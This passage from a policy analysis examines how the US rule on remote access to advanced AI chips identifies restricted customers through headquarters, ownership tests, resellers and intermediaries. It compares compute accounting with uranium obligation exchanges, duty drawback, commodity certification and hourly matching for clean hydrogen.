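| Ultimate parent | Games publisher, Tokyo | An ownership chart and the publisher's accounts |
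| Firm that the model is for | Carmaker, Shanghai | The studio's contract with the carmaker |

The contracting party is the easiest to identify, but knowing who it is gives the operator the least information about who consumes the compute. For example, a Singapore reseller with local owners passes every check but consumes no compute itself.

Payment records can raise doubts about who uses the compute, but they are less useful for settling them. Parents pay their subsidiaries' bills, and lenders sometimes pay a young company's suppliers directly, so a payment from a Dubai company doesn't establish who the user is, though it gives the operator a reason to ask who the Dubai company is. Payment may also matter legally. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau reads its 2023 rule as covering data centre capacity where a restricted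 company is the purchaser. On that reading, a restricted company that buys capacity for someone else to use could still trigger the requirement.

The operator needs the reseller's help to identify the account user. Resellers commonly hold one master account and create accounts under it for their customers, so the operator sees whatever names the reseller entered. The operator then needs documents from the studio to identify its owner, because the Cayman Islands don't publish lists of shareholders. The last link in the ownership chain is easier to establish if the parent is a listed company that names its subsidiaries in its accounts.

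The first five firms all pass screening, because none has its headquarters in a restricted country and the ultimate parent is Japanese. The carmaker appears only in its contract with the studio, and neither firm has a commercial reason to show that contract to a data centre.

A customer's status can also change while its booking stays the same. If the Tokyo publisher sold the holding company to a buyer in Shenzhen, the studio would become a restricted customer on the day of the sale, even if it dropped the carmaker and trained a model for a Malaysian hospital instead. Its staff, logins and bills would not change, so an operator that checked ownership only when the contract began would miss the change in status.

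### Headquarters, ownership and control

The licence requirement in section 744.24 uses the 2023 test of where a firm or its ultimate parent is headquartered, so it covers subsidiaries in any country. Morrison Foerster notes that US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. Legal sources differ on how many countries are in Country Group D:5. Katten names 24 as of the date of the rule, while the National Law Review counts 22, so a compliance officer should take the list from the current regulations.

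A company meets the test if either its own headquarters or its ultimate parent's is in a restricted country. On a literal reading, a German carmaker's separately incorporated subsidiary with its head office in Shanghai is therefore a restricted customer. If the carmaker had only a branch office there, with no separate company, the wording wouldn't cover it. The January 2026 terms for chip sales to China avoid this distinction. The list of remote users that PolicyRisk describes is based on location as well as ultimate parent, so the branch office would count.

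The remote-access rule's licence requirement depends on headquarters and ultimate parent, but the customer checks covered by a note to section 744.24 involve a broader ownership test. According to the National Law Review, data centres must check whether any individual or company based in a restricted country owns or controls the customer, directly or indirectly.

Law firms describe the scope of the licence requirement differently. Jones Day says it covers entities located in a restricted country, or owned or controlled by people or companies there. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes it more narrowly, as covering customers headquartered in a restricted country or ultimately owned by a company headquartered there.

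The two readings give different results for a Singapore company whose only shareholder is an individual living in Beijing. Jones Day's reading would restrict the company, but Milbank's would not, because the company has its headquarters in Singapore and has no parent company. Milbank's reading is closer to the licence requirement's wording as most of the law firms quote it, but an operator would be unwise to rely on it without asking the Bureau, since the customer check has to identify the Beijing shareholder either way. The Bureau could settle the point in a final rule. National Law Review (2026) gives 19 January 2027 as the deadline for comments.

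### What "to or for" covers

Section 744.24 applies when a data centre provides access to compute "to or for" a restricted company. "To" covers the ordinary case of the company's own engineers logging in. "For" covers work that someone else does on the company's behalf, and the Bureau gives three cases of this in the preamble, the explanation that precedes a rule's binding text. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the restriction applies if whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips knows that the data centre serves a permitted customer that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or provides models to a restricted company.

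The Kuala Lumpur studio is an example of the first case. It runs the whole training job to the carmaker's order and hands over the result. The carmaker gets nearly everything it would have got by renting the chips, without needing to employ the engineers. If the rule didn't cover this case, any restricted company could get around it by hiring a contractor.

Participation also covers smaller contributions. Suppose the carmaker does most of the training on its own hardware in Shanghai, and the studio runs only the final stage, in which the model learns from examples of good driving. The studio has participated in the training, though it may have supplied a small fraction of the compute. The law firms mention no minimum share of the work. The lack of a minimum may matter less because section 744.24 still requires access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP at the data centre or linked group.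 But a job on 1,000 chips passes that threshold however short it is.

In the third case, the permitted customer may have trained the model for its own reasons and found the restricted buyer later. Suppose a French company trains a translation model on 5,000 H100s, with an aggregate TPP of 79,160,000, and sells it to publishers around Europe. A year later it sells a copy to a publisher in Beijing. One could count all 5,000 chips as serving the Beijing publisher, or only the chips that made and delivered the copy, which is practically none. The first count would treat one small sale as more than six times the threshold. The second would let a restricted company wait for a permitted one to train a model and then buy it. The three cases as the law firms report them include no rule for choosing between these counts.

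The third case is limited because the exporter must have knowledge at the time of the transaction. A later sale in Beijing therefore can't make an earlier chip delivery a breach. The sale could affect the next delivery if the exporter knows that the data centre's customer now supplies models to restricted companies. The data centre's operator might also need a licence for a change in end use, though it is doubtful that selling a finished file changes the end use of the chips that made it.

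The first case seems well justified. The third is harder to defend in full, because a European software company that sells an ordinary product to a Chinese manufacturer can now create a licensing problem for a data centre that had no part in the sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the aim as preventing circumvention of existing restrictions through remote computing, and selling a product made for other customers isn't obviously circumvention, though supporters could say that the trained model is exactly what the controls are meant to keep from restricted companies. A narrower version could cover only cases where the permitted company trained the model to a restricted company's order, or expected at the time to supply a restricted company.

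### Minority stakes, joint ventures and spin-offs

Ownership tests work well for wholly owned subsidiaries but less well when ownership is divided. Suppose a Chinese investment fund owns 15 percent of an AI company in Paris. Because the company is headquartered in France and the fund isn't its parent, the stake doesn't create a need for a licence to rent it chips. The cloud operator may still have to report the stake in its customer check, because the phrase "direct or indirect ownership" has no stated minimum in the passages that the law firms quote. Taken literally, it would cover any listed company in which someone in Shanghai holds a few shares. Operators will presumably set their own cut-offs, which may differ.

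Even a shareholder with a 30 percent stake may have the right to appoint most of the directors or to block a change of strategy. The customer check therefore covers control as well as ownership, but shareholder agreements are usually private, so the operator will mostly have to rely on the customer's description of them.

It can also be hard to identify the ultimate parent of a joint venture. Suppose a Beijing company and a Munich company each own half of a venture headquartered in Munich. With no majority owner, the venture may have no single ultimate parent, or arguably two. If the Beijing company buys one more percent, the venture probably has a Chinese ultimate parent, and all its compute counts towards the threshold. If the Beijing company sells one percent instead, probably none of the compute counts. The venture's use of compute need not change in either case. Fisheries regulators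 have faced a similar problem with foreign-owned vessels that register locally to use the local quota.

An all-or-nothing test is crude, but it suits a venture that trains models better than a test that counts compute in proportion to ownership. A proportional test would avoid the sudden jump by counting half of the Munich venture's chips as Chinese. But each partner can take away a full copy of a model the venture has trained, so the Beijing partner could get the whole benefit while only half the chips counted as Chinese.

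The Bureau mentions spin-offs in the preamble, which explains the ownership checks as a way to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs", the National Law Review reports. Suppose a Shenzhen company moves its AI team to a new company in Singapore and sells 60 percent of the new company to local investors. The new company's headquarters and majority owners are in Singapore, so it probably isn't restricted, though the customer check will reveal the remaining 40 percent. If the team keeps training models for the Shenzhen company, the word "for" still covers the work. If the new company has become independent and has other customers, there is much less reason to restrict it. An operator can distinguish these cases only by finding out whom the models are for.

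### The suspended affiliates rule

The Bureau has a rule with a definite ownership percentage, but it isn't in force. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 would extend export restrictions from certain listed parties to the foreign companies they own. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains that the parties must own at least 50 percent of the company, directly or indirectly, alone or together. The parties are those on the Entity List and the Military End User List, where the Bureau names companies it considers a risk, and on part of the US government's sanctions list.

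The Affiliates Rule adds together the stakes of listed owners, so it covers companies that a search for a single parent would miss. If three listed companies own 20, 20 and 15 percent of a Dubai firm, their combined 55 percent brings the firm under the rule, although none of them is its parent. The firm is covered even if an unlisted investor owns the other 45 percent and is its largest shareholder.

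The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the Affiliates Rule from 10 November 2025. Dechert connects the suspension with a trade agreement between the United States and China. It was due to end on 9 November 2026, but that day the Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027. The rule will return after that unless the Bureau acts again, and Dechert points out that the Bureau has neither withdrawn the rule nor changed its substance.

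The suspension leaves the ultimate-parent test in section 744.24 intact, so a Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary is a restricted customer whether or not any company in the group is on a list. For now, the suspension removes a way to cover companies that have several listed owners but no restricted headquarters or parent. The 50 percent in the Affiliates Rule, which is a share of a company, is easy to confuse with the 50 percent in the Bureau's reading of its 2023 rule, which is a share of a data centre's compute.

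### Resellers and model interfaces

Resale can hide the size of a customer as well as its identity. Suppose a reseller has 2,000 H100s and rents 50 to each of 40 companies. Each company has an aggregate TPP of 791,600, far below the threshold. If 16 of them have the same parent company in Shenzhen, the group has 800 chips and an aggregate TPP of 12,665,600, just above the threshold. Katten advises operators to track compute by customer group across linked sites for this reason. In this example, the operator would need the names of the reseller's 40 customers and an ownership chart for each.

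A restricted firm's position is less clear when it only sends questions to someone else's model. For example, the Shanghai carmaker might pay the French company for answers through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. The carmaker would never log in to the data centre or receive the model.

There is a reasonable argument that the rule covers this. The chips are processing the carmaker's questions, so in ordinary language the compute is "for" the carmaker, and the rule covers indirect access. The carmaker could also train its own model on the answers. But the preamble's third case is about providing models, not answers. If providing answers were enough, a European airline's chat assistant would be providing compute for any Chinese travel agency that used it.

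Most firms that use an API will send too few questions to keep anything like 758 H100s busy, so this won't matter for them. It could matter for a restricted company that builds a popular app on a foreign model and sends it millions of questions a day. An operator with such a customer would do well to ask the Bureau before assuming that answers don't count.

### Rentals through intermediaries

The best-documented rentals before the new rule were mostly made openly, and most appear to have been lawful under the Bureau's policy at the time. Using more than 50 tender documents from public Chinese databases, Reuters reported in *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals to access high-end US chips, AI* (August 2024) that at least 11 Chinese organisations had sought access to restricted US technology or cloud services. Four named Amazon's cloud service, which they reached through Chinese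 intermediaries.

One of the buyers, Shenzhen University, spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon account with access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. Even at a low price of four dollars per chip-hour, that buys about 7,000 chip-hours, less than a single chip provides in a year. That purchase would almost certainly fall far below the new threshold. These tenders show how easily a restricted customer could rent through an intermediary, but they aren't evidence of large-scale training. They also show little attempt at concealment, since the buyers advertised what they wanted.

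The Wall Street Journal reported a larger case in June 2025. Engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips. If each server held the usual eight chips and these were H100s, their aggregate TPP was about 38 million, roughly three times the present threshold. The company had first rented through a subsidiary in Singapore, and later through a Malaysian company with three local directors and an offshore parent. The change made the real user harder to identify, because an operator that checked only the contracting party would have seen a Malaysian customer. The rental itself wasn't clearly unlawful at the time.

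The Journal described a different arrangement in November 2025. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Jakarta data centre belonging to Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company. Indosat had bought 32 racks from the server maker Aivres with this customer in mind. A rack of this type has a TPP of 2,592,000, according to the National Law Review, so the 32 racks total about 83 million, nearly seven times the threshold. Everyone in the chain apparently knew who would use the chips, so the outcome depended on whether the law required a licence for that user, and better customer checks would have made no difference.

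The Bureau reads the 2023 rule as having required a license for some past rentals. Whether INF Tech's rental required one would depend partly on its share of the Jakarta site's compute, which can't be determined from the number of racks alone. The Bureau could therefore consider a rental that looked lawful in 2025 a violation, even if no one hid anything.

Alleged evasion is separate because it involves a false account of who is using the chips or where they are. The most prominent example is Megaspeed, which is still under investigation. Reports about Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot training models abroad concern rented compute and don't by themselves show deception. A regulator that grouped these cases together would overestimate how much identity checks could achieve, since several of the customers were never hidden.

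### Customer checks, from proposal to duty

Proposals to make cloud providers identify their customers are older than the remote-access rule. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim borrowed the idea from banking, where firms must verify their clients' identities. Providers would check customers who wanted enough compute to build the most advanced models, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. The government would set the compute threshold for these checks and adjust it over time so that ordinary customers were exempt.

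Egan and Heim also saw an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a provider can limit a customer's compute or cut it off at any time, while a government can't easily recover a chip after allowing its export. The US government did not adopt their proposal as they designed it.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, including their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company. The proposal set the ownership threshold at 25 percent, so providers would not have had to list every small shareholder. Providers would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity.

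The department collected comments until April 2024 but had not issued a final rule when the Biden administration ended. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting requirement for AI training. The proposed rule would have applied to US providers wherever their machines were, so it would have produced information about rentals inside the United States, which the remote-access rule does not cover.

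The next step was narrower and aimed at chip sellers. According to the National Law Review, the Bureau's May 2025 guidance directed exporters to look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. Electricity is a rough guide to how many chips a building can run, but it doesn't show who rents them.

Under the remote-access rule, data-centre operators are now expected to screen their customers, and chip sellers are expected to check that screening. According to the National Law Review, to show that it didn't know of a prohibited use, a seller must collect information about the data centre's customer screening and be able to give it to the Bureau. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, the seller is presumed to have known, unless it resolves the problem before going ahead. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer concludes that suppliers can't treat missing customer information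 as evidence that they need no licence.

In the six-firm example, the seller asks the provider about its customers, and the provider hands over its file on the Singapore reseller. The file raises no concerns because the reseller's owners are local, but the provider can't say who uses the 1,000 chips. If it asks the reseller and gets no answer, it is "unable" to provide the information, which puts the seller's next delivery at risk just as a refusal would. The provider then has a strong commercial reason to make the reseller identify the studio, or to stop dealing with the reseller.

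Finding the carmaker is harder. The reseller can name the studio, and the studio can provide an ownership chart showing that its ultimate owner is in Tokyo, without anyone mentioning the carmaker. To find it, the provider has to ask the studio whom the model is for. Katten recommends that operators get written statements about intended uses, including model training, and use contracts that ban use by restricted companies and resale to them, with rights to audit, suspend and terminate.

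Contract terms reach the end of the chain only if each company passes them on, because the provider's contract binds the reseller and the reseller's contract binds the studio. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that operators may have to amend existing agreements, and that their customers may have to amend theirs. A customer midway through a three-year reservation has no obvious reason to agree to an audit it didn't accept when it signed.

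If the studio lies, a provider that asked sensible questions and had no reason for doubt probably lacks the knowledge the rule depends on. That is fair to the provider, but the carmaker still gets its model. The checks work best against companies that would rather lose a customer than sign a false statement. For other companies, the provider has to compare the statement with evidence the customer doesn't control, such as an unexplained payer or a sudden change of owner.

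Operators have little time to do this for existing customers. By Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's calculation, a data centre that was providing a significant volume of compute to restricted companies before the rule must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. Filing an application by then isn't enough. An operator that first learns about the Shanghai carmaker in January will have a few weeks to get the licence or end the booking.

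## How other regulators account for goods that can be swapped

Even after an operator has identified the Shanghai carmaker behind a booking, it can't usefully say which chips the carmaker used. Uranium processors, exporters and power companies have had the same difficulty for decades. Once a plant has mixed Australian uranium with uranium from elsewhere, nobody can separate the Australian atoms, yet Australia's conditions on their use still apply. Regulators in these industries have mostly stopped following the physical item. They keep accounts of quantities instead, and restrict swaps that would make those accounts misleading.

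### Uranium with conditions attached

Australia exports uranium only to countries and parties that have signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with it, according to its safeguards office, ASNO. The buyer promises to use the uranium only for peaceful purposes, and officials call uranium covered by this promise "obligated". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also binds US companies to the promise through its regulation *Restrictions on the use of Australian-obligated source material*.

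*Nuclear Material* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how uranium mined in Australia and processed in plants using Canadian, European and Japanese technology may carry obligations to all four partners by the time it reaches a US reactor. Under the NRC's reporting instructions, companies that process uranium with foreign-obligated equipment must normally add the equipment's obligation to the uranium. This is probably the closest precedent for a licence on AI chips, because the condition starts on a machine and passes to whatever the machine produces.

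*Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) contains the European Union's accounting rules. Operators give each quantity of uranium a code for the obligation it carries, but they may mix quantities with different codes unless an agreement specifically prohibits it. Two principles keep the accounts meaningful after mixing.

The equivalence principle lets an obligation move from one batch of nuclear material to an equivalent batch. The European criteria for equivalence cover the material's quantity, category, isotopic composition, physical form, chemical form and state. *Safeguards on Australian Uranium Exports*, from Australia's foreign ministry, adds that a company can't substitute lower-quality material, so natural or depleted uranium can't replace enriched uranium.

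The proportionality principle covers processing. Suppose an enrichment plant mixes 300 kg of Australian-obligated natural uranium with 700 kg of unobligated natural uranium. It turns the 1,000 kg into about 110 kg of enriched uranium for reactor fuel and 890 kg of depleted uranium, which has few uses. Because 30 percent of the input was Australian-obligated, 30 percent of each output is too, which comes to 33 kg of the enriched uranium and 267 kg of the depleted uranium.

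If the plant could choose freely, it could put all 300 kg of the obligation on the depleted uranium. The total would still be right, but all the valuable product would be free of Australia's conditions. The NRC tells companies not to do this, and gives the example of moving obligations onto waste so that material that isn't waste becomes unobligated. Australia allows an exchange only if it reduces neither the quality nor the quantity of the material under Australian safeguards, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Obligation Exchanges*.

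### Exchanging obligations without moving uranium

Suppose the enrichment plant's 33 kg of obligated uranium is in New Mexico, and a fuel factory in another state has 50 kg of identical unobligated uranium. A customer of the factory wants 20 kg with an Australian obligation. The two companies can exchange obligations on 20 kg without moving any uranium, which leaves the plant with 13 kg of obligated uranium and the factory with 20 kg. Each company reports the exchange to a national database, which automatically compares the two reports.

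US facilities made 817 such exchanges between October 2003 and November 2015, according to GAO, and commercial companies made all but 15 of them. Companies used exchanges because their customers wanted uranium with particular obligations, or with none, and shipping uranium is expensive and carries safety risks. One company told the auditors that it "could not operate" without them. The count excludes swaps between customer accounts inside a single facility, which companies don't report to the national database but which one company said happen frequently. These swaps are the nearest equivalent to a scheduler moving jobs around a compute pool.

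The European procedure involves more advance checking. An operator asks the European Commission for permission, lists the batches and explains why it needs the exchange and how it will use the material afterwards. Operators with a lot of mixed material can also use pool accounting, with prior approval. The operator reports everything in the pool under one code and doesn't have to say which obligation applies to which container, but it must know the total for each obligation at all times and send those totals to the Commission every month.

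GAO reports that 17 US facilities had negative balances of obligated uranium at some point between annual checks, meaning they had given away more than they had. It compares this to writing a cheque before the money is in the account. Officials attributed the negative balances at 11 of the facilities to short reporting delays, but one of those 11 had a negative balance for 18 months, from February 2006 to August 2007, and corrected it by exchanging obligations with another facility. The government has since started a monthly report on balances, and GAO has closed its related recommendations as implemented.

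The rules also depend on where officials draw the line between equivalent and different material. Shoemaker (2022), in *Meeting with NMMSS Users Community to Discuss Foreign Obligation Reporting Requirements*, lists the four US categories of enriched uranium, which are divided at 5, 20 and 80 percent enrichment. A company needs prior approval to move an obligation across one of these lines, and the NRC applies this rule to blending as well as exchanges. When fuel makers began planning fuel enriched to more than 5 percent, they asked the government to move the lowest line to 10 percent. Officials preferred to leave it in place and approve the necessary changes in advance, partly because moving it could affect 26 account holders and years of records. New AI chips appear more often than new reactor fuels, so a chip regulator might have to reconsider its categories every year or two.

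DFAT acknowledges the worry that Australian atoms could end up in a weapons programme under these rules, but considers it unrealistic. The Parliament of Australia's *Equivalence and Proportionality* compares the system to a bank, whose depositors don't expect their own notes back. This seems a good answer for the atoms themselves, since one atom of uranium-235 is as useful as another.

Nuclear accounting is a weaker answer to displacement, which it was never designed to prevent. The United States makes tritium, a form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons, in a reactor that must run on unobligated fuel, meaning fuel not covered by peaceful-use promises to other countries. GAO reports that three companies exchanged obligations in 2014 and 2015 to preserve unobligated uranium for that reactor, and that officials expected one or two more such exchanges a year. No obligated uranium went to the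 weapons programme, so everyone kept their promises. But obligated uranium replaced unobligated uranium in civilian use, leaving more unobligated uranium for making tritium. The invented provider can do the same with its chips.

Governments have sometimes restricted exchanges for reasons that have little to do with accounting. Two batches of uranium can be equivalent for a reactor but differ in a way that matters politically. European companies used to routinely arrange "flag swaps", which exchanged obligations between uranium at different sites. According to *The EURATOM Supply Agency*, the agency that oversees the European Community's nuclear fuel contracts reviewed these swaps in 1988 and began to inhibit them. The paper also describes a related policy against swaps of uranium from southern Africa.

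### Refunding duty on goods that never left

A US company that imports goods, pays duty on them and later exports them can generally get 99 percent of the duty back, as PolicyRisk's *Drawback and Refunds* explains. This refund, called drawback, also covers products made from imported materials, so that US manufacturers don't have to include the duty in their export prices.

A manufacturer that buys the same material at home and abroad will often store it all in one warehouse. Substitution drawback lets it claim a refund of import duties without proving which material went into which product. According to the eCFR's *Substitution drawback*, the online text of the federal regulation, a company can claim even if none of the imported material went into the exported goods. The material it used only has to share an eight-digit code with the imported material in the US tariff schedule, the government's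 classification of imports.

The test used to be less mechanical. Justia's *2015 US Code* (2015) preserves the earlier wording, under which the two materials had to be of the "same kind and quality" and the manufacturer had three years to use them. In 2016 Congress replaced this standard with the tariff code and allowed five years from the date of import, according to CustomsMobile. Importers already have to declare the code, so using it for drawback avoids much of the argument about quality. But a single code can cover both cheap and expensive versions of a product.

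Suppose a shirt maker imports 100,000 metres of cotton fabric at $9 a metre and pays 10 percent duty, or $90,000. It makes shirts for export from 100,000 metres of US fabric that has the same code but costs only $6 a metre. If it had imported the cheaper fabric, it would have paid $60,000. Under the "lesser of" rule, which US Customs and Border Protection put into effect in CBP's *Modernized Drawback* (2018), the smaller sum sets the refund. The company gets 99 percent of $60,000, or $59,400, whereas 99 percent of what it actually paid would be $89,100. (The prices and the duty rate are invented.)

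The "lesser of" rule serves the same purpose as the ban on moving obligations onto nuclear waste. Both let a company swap goods but stop it from profiting from a difference in quality that the equivalence test misses. The nuclear rule is stricter because proportionality decides where the obligation goes, whereas a drawback claimant can choose which of its imports from the past five years to use and will prefer those on which it paid the most duty.

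Some goods have stricter rules. The customs broker Alliance CHB says that exporters of petroleum products have only 180 days from the date of import, and that companies exporting substituted goods unused can't rely on a tariff code described as "Other". These codes cover goods that don't fit elsewhere, so two products with the same code may have almost nothing in common.

The claimant must keep the records. According to the eCFR, each claim must have an import tracing number that links the import to any substituted material and the final export. It must also give the import's ten-digit code, value, quantity, unit of measure and duty paid. CBP prohibits double drawback, meaning a second refund on the same import, and the tracing number makes it easier to detect. A company that can't produce the records doesn't get the refund, so it has a strong reason to keep them in order.

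### Certified goods and certificates without goods

Schemes that certify commodities such as palm oil and timber have to decide how closely the product a customer receives must match the claim on its label. They use four main arrangements, called chain-of-custody models. The table applies them to palm oil.

| Model | What the seller does | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Identity preservation | Keeps one certified plantation's oil apart from all other oil | Oil from that plantation |
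| Segregation | Mixes oil from several certified plantations but keeps uncertified oil out | Certified oil, though not from a known plantation |
| Mass balance | Mixes certified and uncertified oil, and sells only as much "certified" oil as it bought | Oil that may be partly or wholly uncertified |
| Book and claim | Sells certificates separately from the oil | A certificate, with oil from any source |

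Costs generally fall from the top of the table to the bottom, because separate tanks, ships and pipes are expensive. Ring-fencing chips for particular customers is a form of segregation and is also expensive, because the operator can't lend idle chips from one group to the other.

Mass balance resembles the nuclear system but usually gives the seller more freedom. A refinery that mixes 300 tonnes of certified oil with 700 tonnes of ordinary oil can sell 300 tonnes as fully certified to customers who will pay extra. Under a proportional rule, all 1,000 tonnes would be 30 percent certified. For palm oil, the refinery's freedom to choose does little harm, because the money from the 300 tonnes still supports certified plantations. The same freedom would defeat the purpose of a rule meant to keep something away from a particular buyer, because the seller could assign that buyer the share with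 no conditions.

A mass-balance scheme also needs a period, often three months, within which purchases of certified oil must cover deliveries. A refinery can then deliver oil as certified in January and buy the certified oil to cover it in March.

Renewable electricity is hard to sell except by book and claim, because power from every generator mixes once it enters the grid. A registry issues a certificate for each megawatt-hour that a wind or solar farm produces. The farm sells its electricity locally and can sell the certificate to a company hundreds of miles away. When that company claims to have used renewable power, the registry cancels the certificate so nobody else can use it.

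In most schemes the company has about a year to match certificates with its consumption. It can run a factory every night on power from gas plants and cover that power with certificates from solar farms that produce nothing at night. The accounts balance, but they may be a poor measure of emissions. California has had a related problem with imported power, where sellers can reassign clean electricity on paper to the buyers who need it.

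### Hourly matching for hydrogen

A large US tax credit for clean hydrogen made the timing of certificates important. The credit, in section 45V of the tax code, is worth up to $3 a kilogram if emissions are low enough. An electrolyser makes hydrogen by using electricity to split water, so its emissions depend almost entirely on where the electricity comes from. The government therefore had to decide which certificates would count.

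Suppose a 10-megawatt electrolyser runs day and night, using 240 megawatt-hours a day. At about 50 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, it makes 4,800 kg of hydrogen a day. Its owner buys certificates from a solar farm that produces 30 megawatts for eight hours a day, which is also 240 megawatt-hours. The two totals match over a day or a year.

The solar farm's output and the electrolyser's consumption don't match hour by hour. While the sun is up, the electrolyser uses only 80 of the farm's 240 megawatt-hours, and it draws another 160 from the grid when the farm is producing nothing. If gas plants supply that grid power and emit 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, they emit 64 tonnes a day, or about 13 kg per kilogram of hydrogen. The usual method of making hydrogen from natural gas emits roughly 10 kg. The owner could therefore collect a clean-hydrogen subsidy for a process that emits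 more carbon dioxide than the one it replaces.

Supporters of annual matching argue that the solar farm's other 160 megawatt-hours can let gas plants elsewhere shut down during the day, and that this saving cancels the extra emissions at night. That is correct for a grid that burns gas around the clock, but not for one where some midday solar power already goes to waste, and more grids are reaching that point. Hourly matching avoids the need to predict what the surplus would replace, because the electrolyser must use the power in the hour when the farm produces it.

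Hydrogen producers bear the cost. The owner in the example must either stop the electrolyser for 16 hours a day, which spreads the price of the machine over much less hydrogen, or pay for batteries or a mixture of wind and solar power. Producers argued that this would make the first projects fail before equipment became cheaper. Many registries also weren't ready to issue certificates showing the hour of production.

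The United States and the European Union compromised by delaying the hourly matching requirement until 2030. The US Treasury's final regulations of January 2025 allow annual matching until then. In July 2025 Congress limited the credit to plants whose construction begins before 2028, but it did not change the matching rules. The EU's 2023 rules for renewable hydrogen allow monthly matching until the end of 2029 and require hourly matching after that, with an exception for hours when electricity is very cheap. Producers have lobbied for more time.

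An electrolyser can meet an hourly matching rule without causing any new clean power to be generated. Its owner could buy certificates from an old solar farm, and the farm's previous customers would go back to using gas power. The US regulations therefore also require, with some exceptions, that the generator started operating no more than 36 months before the hydrogen plant. This only approximates incremental attribution, because a new farm might have opened anyway, but officials can check the date. The generator must also be in the same region as the hydrogen plant.

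### Which of these conditions compute meets

All three systems depend on a unit that stays the same when the goods change hands. A gram of uranium at a given enrichment is the same in Ohio and in France, and so is a megawatt-hour. Customs officers have a unit of measure for each tariff code. Compute has a fairly consistent unit when the chips are identical, because an hour on one H100 is worth about as much as an hour on another with similar network connections. The unit is less consistent across different chips, because TPP gives an official conversion rate but the actual rate depends on what the customer is running.

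The nuclear system also depends on a closed group of account holders. About 420 organisations report to the US database, GAO says, and an obligation can't leave one account without entering another. Australia exchanges annual reports with each of its treaty partners, according to ASNO's *Output 1.3*. Electricity registries are open to more companies, but each still needs an account to hold a certificate. Drawback is simpler because the claimant deals directly with the government that collected the duty. Compute has no comparable account requirement, so a broker can start reselling capacity without telling any regulator.

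Accounting for swapped goods also requires that someone other than the interested company can check the figures. Inspectors can weigh uranium, customs officials already have the import declaration, and a power company usually reads the meter. With compute, the operator writes the only detailed log. The parties may also have less reason to report accurately. In a nuclear exchange the two companies file separate reports, and a drawback claimant loses money if its records are poor, but a compute operator and a restricted customer may both prefer to report too little.

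Each system also sets a period within which accounts must balance. It is a year for most US nuclear facilities, five years for most drawback claims and, eventually, an hour for hydrogen. A regulator could choose any period for compute, since schedulers record times to the second. The choice matters more for compute than for uranium or cloth because compute cannot be stored.

### An unused hour can't be saved

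The facility that had a negative balance for 18 months could correct its accounts by finding more obligated uranium, because the uranium still existed. But if the hypothetical provider lets its restricted customer use 1,000 too many licensed chips in March, it can't correct this by leaving 1,000 chips idle in September. That would waste the idle hours, and the customer would still have whatever it computed in March.

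This makes long accounting periods risky. If a licence allowed a restricted customer an average of 500 chips over a year, the customer could use 6,000 chips in January and none for the next 11 months, and still comply. The total amount of computing would be the same as with steady use, so this might be harmless for some purposes. But the customer could finish in one month a training run that would otherwise have taken the whole year, so the limit would fail if the regulator wanted to slow the customer down. The same flexibility does much less harm in drawback, where the worst result is that the government refunds some duty it should have kept.

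Checking use over short periods wouldn't catch everything. The hypothetical provider could show that permitted customers had used all its licensed chips in every hour, while the restricted customer went on using the others. As with the old solar farm, hourly checks don't show whether displacement occurred.

Computing is also harder to check after the event. An inspector who doubts a uranium account can measure the uranium, but counting chips doesn't show who used them last month. That evidence has to come from records made at the time, and if the operator deleted or falsified them, there may be nothing else to check. Electricity is by far the closest of the three in this respect, because once a megawatt-hour has been used, only the meter reading remains.

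Computing hours can't be stored, so an operator can't build up a stock of unrestricted hours and release them to a restricted customer later, as a refinery can with oil. This helps the regulator, because each period's account can start from zero. But an operator with 500 idle chips permanently loses the income from those hours, so it has a strong reason to sell them cheaply to whoever will take them, often at short notice, when it has the least time to find out who the customer is.

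A trained model outlasts the computing that produced it. In the nuclear system, an obligation on uranium carries over to whatever an operator makes from it, including the plutonium that forms in a reactor, so a company can't escape the obligation by using up the uranium. An equivalent rule for compute would attach the condition to the trained model as well as to the hours spent training it. Section 744.24 goes some way towards this by covering data centres whose customers supply models to restricted companies. But plutonium is easier to track than a model because it is difficult to make and can be weighed. Anyone who has a model can copy it in minutes, and no account of quantities would show how many copies exist.

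## How other regulators stop quotas from being shuffled

Uranium processors and duty-drawback claimants can swap goods because their regulators wrote rules for swapping. A quota is easier to undermine, because a company can sometimes meet it by changing who gets what, which improves the company's own figures without changing the total. Electricity importers in California, Spanish fishing companies and American pharmacies all had some chance to do this, and their regulators responded in quite different ways.

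### Clean power for California, coal for its neighbours

Since 2013 California has capped greenhouse gas emissions from much of its economy. Companies covered by the cap must hand in an allowance for each tonne they emit, and they can trade allowances with each other. Electricity was awkward to include because the state imports so much of it. *Downstream regulation of CO2 emissions in California's electricity sector* (Bushnell, Chen and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2013) puts imports at about a third of the state's electricity in 2008 and half of that sector's emissions. California has no authority over a coal plant in Arizona, so the California Air Resources Board (CARB) requires the importer that first delivers the power to the state's grid to hand in the allowances.

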